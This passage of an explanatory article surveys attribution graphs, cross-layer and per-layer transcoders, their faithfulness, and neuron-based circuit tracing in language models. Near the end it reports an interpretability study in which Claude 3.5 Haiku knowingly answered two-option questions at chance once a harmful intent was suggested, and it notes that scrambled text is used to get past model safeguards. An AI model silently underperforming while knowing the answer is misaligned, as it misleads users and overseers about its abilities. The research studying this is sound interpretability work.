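where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to the output in proportion to that response. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same position is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 4 and the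 dot product 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's input. Only the activation depends on the prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people can interpret the features. They looked at 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, shuffled together, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others. The sample is small and the judgments are subjective, but transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features.

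Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the residual stream at one layer, but they help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

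$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 1 therefore has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

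The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{MSE}}$, penalises differences from the real MLP outputs, and the sparsity loss penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strong feature stronger barely raises the penalty, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$, the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors, stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

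The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures are 30 million, 235 and 21.7 percent. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

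### A copy that is exact on one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT in place of all the MLPs. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and even with the largest CLT, the replacement model predicted the same next token as 18L on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build attribution graphs from a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt and differs from the general one in two ways.

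One change is to add error terms. At each layer and position, the researchers subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed vector. The other change is to freeze attention and normalisation, so each head keeps its attention weights from the original run and the rescaling step before each layer divides by the same number as in that run.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. If the CLT had learned nothing, the error terms would supply every MLP output and the match would still be exact, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

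### Why a feature's input is the sum of its edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the input of $t$ rises for each unit of that activation. In full,

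$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the residual stream. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a vector written at layer $\ell$ travels to the position and layer of $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For an embedding or an error term, the vector itself replaces the activation and decoder vectors in the formula.

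These edges are exact only because of the freezing. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives the word "Digital" an attention weight of 0.6. If a feature at "Digital" doubles from 1 to 2, the amount that reaches the end doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. If the attention weight could respond, it might rise to 0.8, and the amount would be 1.6. How far it rose would depend on everything else the head compares, so no fixed share of the result would belong to the feature. Normalisation causes the same problem, because the divisor depends on the whole residual stream. With both frozen, everything between one feature and the next consists of multiplying by constants and adding, so the total input of $t$ before its threshold is

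$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If two features contribute 3 and −0.5 to a target and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 3. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass from the target gives all its incoming edges.

Attribution patching also uses gradients, but to estimate how a nonlinear function responds to a large change. In the local replacement model, the response between features is linear, so the edge weights need no correction. It is still uncertain whether the replacement model responds to changes as the original model does.

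Freezing attention also leaves a gap in the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why attention went there. That is the interesting part of this example, because induction heads work by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" before.

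Transcoders are not strictly necessary. Arora and colleagues use the RelP rules to build attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons. The nodes are therefore units of the real model, but some are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

### Indirect influence

A token in the prompt usually affects the answer through chains of features. To measure such effects, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. From here on, $A$ stands for the matrix of these normalised edges, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The matrix $A^2$ therefore contains all paths of two steps, $A^3$ all paths of three, and the total influence is

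$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The shortcut works because in the product $(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots)$ every term except $I$ cancels. The sum has a last nonzero term, since the graph has no loops and so no path can go on forever.

Take a graph with one logit, one feature and one prompt token. The logit gets 0.75 of its input from the feature and 0.25 from an error term. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from another error term. The token's influence on the logit is

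$$0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

and the error terms account for the remaining 0.4, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 passes through the feature.

The value 0.6 is this graph's replacement score, the fraction of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Ameisen and colleagues also report a completeness score, which is more lenient. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it, completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with their influence on the logit as weights. In the small graph, the logit has a weight of 1 and the feature 0.75, so completeness is

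$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.75} \approx 0.77$$

It is higher because the logit gets full credit for its input from the feature, although part of what activated the feature was error.

Both scores ignore whether an edge raises or lowers its target. If a node receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, even though the two nearly cancel. The original weights preserve the sign, so readers of the graph need them too. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features related to basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

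### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability, and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80 percent of the total influence. It then ranks the remaining edges in a similar way and keeps the top edges that account for 98 percent. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

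Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds are arbitrary. The table shows their results from varying the node threshold on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG". Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
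| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. A small number of nodes carry much of the influence, but many others each carry a little, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding nodes.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them and looking at the tokens they promote, and combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In one graph, three features at the word "Digital" respond to different capitalisations and contexts, but they form one group because only the initial D matters for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

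The simplified diagrams in their paper show only the groups they consider most noteworthy. They chose not to score these diagrams, because a diagram may leave out necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. A diagram can therefore be less complete than the pruned graph it is drawn from. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, does score such selections. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its versions of the two scores count only features that the user has grouped, so these scores can't be compared with those for a whole graph.

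### The National Digital Analytics Group

Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. In the graph, three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym and that the N is already there.

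The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. If they are right, a word can matter to the answer even when the graph shows it having almost no influence.

To test the graph, they changed one group of features at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. They froze attention and set each feature in the group to the negative of its usual activation. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts.

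However, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to "say _A" containing a single feature, while "say D_" contains six, and to "say _A" acting on the output only through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" five times as strongly did affect the logit. This supports a causal link, but it also suggests that the diagram overstates this step's importance in the ordinary run.

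The experiments are also more favourable to the graph than they may seem. With attention frozen, the effect on the next group is almost guaranteed, because the intervention adds up the same linear effects that define the edge. Effects on later groups are the real test. For each intervention, the researchers also chose the range of layers that changed the logit most, and a CLT feature never has a negative activation in an ordinary run.

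### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" produces a graph with several parallel paths. One path handles the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table feature. This feature then activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths handle the size of the numbers with varying precision and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Late features combine the two signals and promote 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

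The lookup features are there because a feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, so it can't detect a particular total in one step. Before the threshold, its response to $a+b$ has the form $u(a) + v(b)$, and therefore

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

since both sides contain the same four terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive response to 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must then also have a positive response, though neither equals 5. Features for specific pairs of digits provide an intermediate step that gets around this limit.

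Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time, as they had for the acronym. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

The model's answers after these changes are harder to explain. With the 6 suppressed, it confidently gave 98, which would fit keeping the tens digit and doubling the remaining 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But with the 9 suppressed, it gave 91, whereas doubling the 6 would have given 92. Both answers stayed in the nineties, as expected if the paths are separate. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over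 a wider range, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the features for sums near 92 may set the width of that range.

Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition because researchers can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. These plots exposed mistakes in labels based only on example texts. Ameisen and colleagues had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the examples where it was active. The plot showed that it responded more specifically to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable in less structured areas, such as refusing requests.

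It also isn't certain that the model itself looks up pairs of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, because some of their features repeat with periods that match the helix, although others, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, don't fit it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen are more cautious in a 2025 report on replications of the method by researchers from five organisations. They explain that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they may split a smooth structure into many separate entries. The interventions show that the lookup features affect the answer as expected, but they don't settle whether the model's own computation is divided this way.

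### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT), a simpler design from Dunefsky and colleagues, is trained separately for each MLP. PLTs are easier to train than a CLT, which in a model with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters for the same number of features. But PLT graphs tend to have longer paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activate more features for Copenhagen. A CLT feature can write directly to all later layers, so the CLT graph reduces this chain to features in layer 1. On a prompt about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

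Long paths lower the replacement score because each step can add error. If features account for 0.8 of the input at each step, a two-step path keeps 0.64 of the influence and a four-step path keeps 0.41. This may be why, on another prompt, the CLT and the PLTs had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

However, the shorter graph isn't necessarily closer to what the model does. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also occurs in the original model, as it may, the CLT graph is simpler but less accurate.

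Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues found in the GPT-2 experiments in the 2025 replication report that CLTs generally did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. Imitating the model more closely didn't always improve the graph. Adding a linear shortcut to each PLT reduced its reconstruction error without raising the replacement score. In another experiment, further training brought a replacement model's outputs closer to GPT-2's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Such scores depend on the prompts and the number of active features, so they don't show that these graphs are better than those for 18L.

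### Open-source tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme developed it with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the replication report.

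Given a prompt, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so by default the library considers at most 7,500 features per graph. It then prunes and displays the graph, and users can change features and see how this affects the output. The version Hanna and colleagues described worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The package page for *circuit-tracer* now also lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with a CLT, and Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with PLTs.

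Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an earlier Anthropic experiment on Gemma-2 2B. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. A similar prompt about Oakland activates features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their strength in the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent.

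The result supports the idea that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital. But the swap required activations far beyond those on either prompt, so it doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that step. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly large changes, and they suspect that the features they altered capture only part of the mechanism.

Newer tools address some of the original method's limits. A 2026 Neuronpedia update lists a tool from the research group OpenMOSS whose graphs also trace how attention weights arise. This would help with cases like "Aunt Sally".

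## How well attribution graphs match the model

The local replacement model matches the original by construction on the prompt it was built for, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way. Two programs might both return 42 for 6 × 7, one by adding 6 seven times and the other by looking the answer up in a table. An intervention can distinguish them, because skipping one addition lowers the first program's answer to 36, while the second has no addition to skip.

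Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for a match between the mechanisms themselves. They test for it by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

### Agreement on the next token

A simpler test compares only the models' outputs. The general replacement model, which has no error terms and does not hold attention fixed, predicted the same next token as 18L only about half the time. But the test was deliberately hard, since it included only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This excluded the many tokens that are almost certain from the context, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

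Much higher figures have since appeared for open transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that store facts about a user between conversations. It reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B built from PLTs. But its prompts end partway through a line of JSON, a strict data format that often leaves few plausible continuations. The tests are too different for the two figures to show how much transcoders have improved.

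High agreement with the model does not mean that the graphs pick out the features that matter. Mao and colleagues set the top ten features of each traced circuit to zero, then did the same to random features in the same layers. In the 0.6B model, when the task was to choose whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact, zeroing the traced features changed the answer's probability by 26 percentage points more than zeroing the random ones. When the task was to extract a fact from a conversation or answer a question from memory, the difference was about 1 point or less, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 4B model, the difference was at least 37 points on all three tasks. The smaller model may spread extraction and question answering over more than ten features, or it may do them mostly through attention, which these graphs don't trace.

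### Agreement after an intervention

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature from the original model, one at a time. They compared the resulting change in the output, measured by KL divergence, with the influence that the graph assigned to the feature. Total influence, which includes paths through other features, predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

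They then did the same for pairs of features, comparing the influence the graph gives one feature over another with how much removing the first feature changed the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph puts all the effects in the right order. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and with attention frozen, some of the direct effects are bound to match.

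The strictest test compares the internal states of the two models after the same change. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. An error in direction of that size would by itself leave

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

of the squared effect unexplained, so at this point the size of the effect seems to be roughly right and the direction somewhat off.

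The discrepancies then grow with every layer. Errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size can become very large, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large before the next layer, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one. PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but accumulated slightly faster in the largest models.

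A link between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a chain that runs through most of the model. The case studies, such as the acronym and the sum, were less demanding because they mainly tested whether whole groups of features went up or down. All these figures leave out any error from freezing attention, because attention was frozen in the original model too.

### A transcoder that memorises

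It may seem odd that a transcoder could reproduce an MLP's output accurately and still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example. The network to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The training inputs are mostly zeros, with a few random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them finds almost exactly these two units for each number. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

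$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature activates on $p$ and produces $p$, although the network has no unit that treats $p$ as special.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ because that takes one active feature instead of the three needed to handle it in the ordinary way. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

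The two mechanisms agree on $p$ but respond differently to changes. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising feature's activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.5, the real network returns (0.5, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. The feature's activation falls to 0.5, and if no other feature takes over, the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), making three independent numbers depend on each other.

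Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the real network at $p$, changing one number affects only its own output, while for the memorising feature every one of the first three numbers affects all three outputs. Olah added a penalty for the gap between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

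Computing this in full would take a lot of compute, but comparing the two along random directions gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorising feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

Matching the transcoder's Jacobian to the model's is only a partial solution. A transcoder can improve the match without becoming more faithful by learning barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian with almost no loss of sparsity. In a real model, where one neuron may serve several concepts, part of the Jacobian is also probably a by-product not worth copying. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

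Language models do memorise some passages, and a feature for a memorised passage correctly describes the model. But the toy example shows that finding such a feature isn't enough to tell whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT can also leave out a step that the model really takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons:

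$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$. The last neuron therefore gets 2 − 1 = 1 when both pairs differ, and 0 or less otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each activated on only one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The CLT therefore shows two separate one-step circuits, one from the inputs to the intermediate values and one from the inputs to the answer. The real network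 computes the answer from the intermediate values, through a connection between the layers that is missing from the CLT's circuits. Cutting that connection in the network destroys the answer.

The training objective favours this shortcut. When $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, the real network has three active neurons, $e$, $g$ and $i$, but the CLT needs only one active feature. Having an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty, which depends on the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features with one such vector each would count for 2. A PLT feature can write only to its own layer, so PLTs can't learn this shortcut.

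A CLT for a language model could skip only some of the steps, because recognising every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. There is some evidence that CLTs do skip steps. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers, whereas the PLT features' contribution built up evenly through the model.

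We would expect this shift of activity to early layers if CLTs skip steps. But a CLT that merges a chain of near-identical features, as in the Copenhagen example, would also cause it, and that may be harmless. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so we can't use the figures to distinguish the two cases. To find out whether a model works out an answer in stages or looks it up, it seems wise to build a graph with each kind of transcoder and see whether the intermediate steps appear in both.

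### What frozen attention hides

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", and better transcoders wouldn't fix this. Researchers had already explained how induction heads find the right word in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards on this example.

Attribution graphs can leave out the step that explains an answer, and the omission matters more when nobody has worked out the mechanism. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered B. In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice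 questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They think the features draw attention to the right option, but they describe much of this account as conjecture.

Attention scores can be traced too. If $u_s$ is what feature $s$ contributes at the attending position $i$, and $v_t$ what feature $t$ contributes at the attended position $j$, then before scaling

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_s \sum_t u_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_t + \text{error terms}$$

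where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also share the work, in which case no single head shows the whole mechanism.

### A test on withheld answers

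Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies this method to a behaviour that an ordinary attribution graph would miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two options per question. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

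The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, so the information about which was right was mostly intact. However, the heads that normally attend to the right option often attended to the wrong one instead. Late layers did not reverse a correct choice.

The feature pairs may explain this. Normally, a query-side feature for needing an answer interacts with the "correct answer" feature on the key side and raises the right option's score. This still happened after a harmful statement, but a second query-side feature also interacted with key-side features for harmful content and lowered the score. On other texts, this second feature is active where the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with the harmful-content features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random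 pairs. In an invented example where two options start with equal scores, if the first pair adds 3 to the right option's score, that option gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much attention as the other. If the second pair then subtracts 3, both options get the same attention.

Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. The second result is stronger evidence because it leaves the feature's other effects on the model unchanged.

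The key side fits less well. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answers, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm across many layers and features. The "refuse and redirect" feature also interacts with error terms in ways the researchers haven't worked out, so even here the list of pairs is incomplete.

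### Error nodes and suppressed features

Tracing stops at error nodes because they have no incoming edges. This is tolerable in many graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. A CLT does worst on text unlike its training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text.

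Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they omit features whose inactivity helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. This gap would remain even if the CLT had no reconstruction error.

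Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at every feature that was active on either. The comparison works well, but the researcher has to guess beforehand what might be missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

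In 2026, several researchers argued for going back to the model's own neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the research company Goodfire, presents the general case as a working hypothesis. Many researchers had given up on neurons because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues that design flaws and weak tools, rather than superposition, made neurons hard to interpret in the image model that supplied much of the early evidence. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

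Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons give circuits as small as learned features do. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the verb that fits a subject, such as "does" or "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Ranking the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

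Arora and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations. It lost nearly all of that preference when they set only those 200 to their averages. They ran these tests on the original model, using held-out sentences. Verb agreement is a simple task with a fixed sentence pattern, though, so harder behaviour may well need many more neurons.

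A small circuit helps only if people can tell what its neurons do. Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate this interpretation. It groups neurons by which prompt tokens activate them and which answers they promote, and a language model then describes each group. On prompts about state capitals, a second model used the descriptions to predict the groups' effects on the output. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, compared with 0.65 when it used descriptions written by people. The two kinds of description were about equally good for predicting what activates a group. Arora and colleagues also found that beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain why a neuron is active, so a label based on nearby words can easily mislead.

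Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, the experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely has anything to do with the description.

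A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. When they examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

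The evidence on sparsity is more mixed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 92.2 percent figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Tigges and colleagues' rule from 7.8 to about 18 percent. These counts are for preserving all of a model's predictions, so a circuit for one answer can be far smaller. Still, they make it unlikely that anyone could read everything a large model does on a token.

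Tracing neurons removes the problems of a learned substitute. There is no reconstruction error, so there are no error nodes, and there is no transcoder that might memorise an input or skip a step. Researchers can also follow the same neurons through further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its earlier version to find the ones responsible for a newly trained behaviour.

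Neuron graphs still have the other limits. The RelP rules can make a neuron graph wrong about how the model would respond to a large change, and a neuron graph would explain "Aunt Sally" no better than a CLT does. ADAG also scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, so an inactive neuron scores zero even if the answer depends on its staying inactive.

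## From one prompt to other prompts

An attribution graph that is accurate in every detail about how Gemma-2 2B gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" may not apply to a prompt about Oakland, or to the same question in different words. To learn about other prompts, researchers can average over many, which hides the differences between them, or trace each one separately and compare the results.

### One query or a whole task

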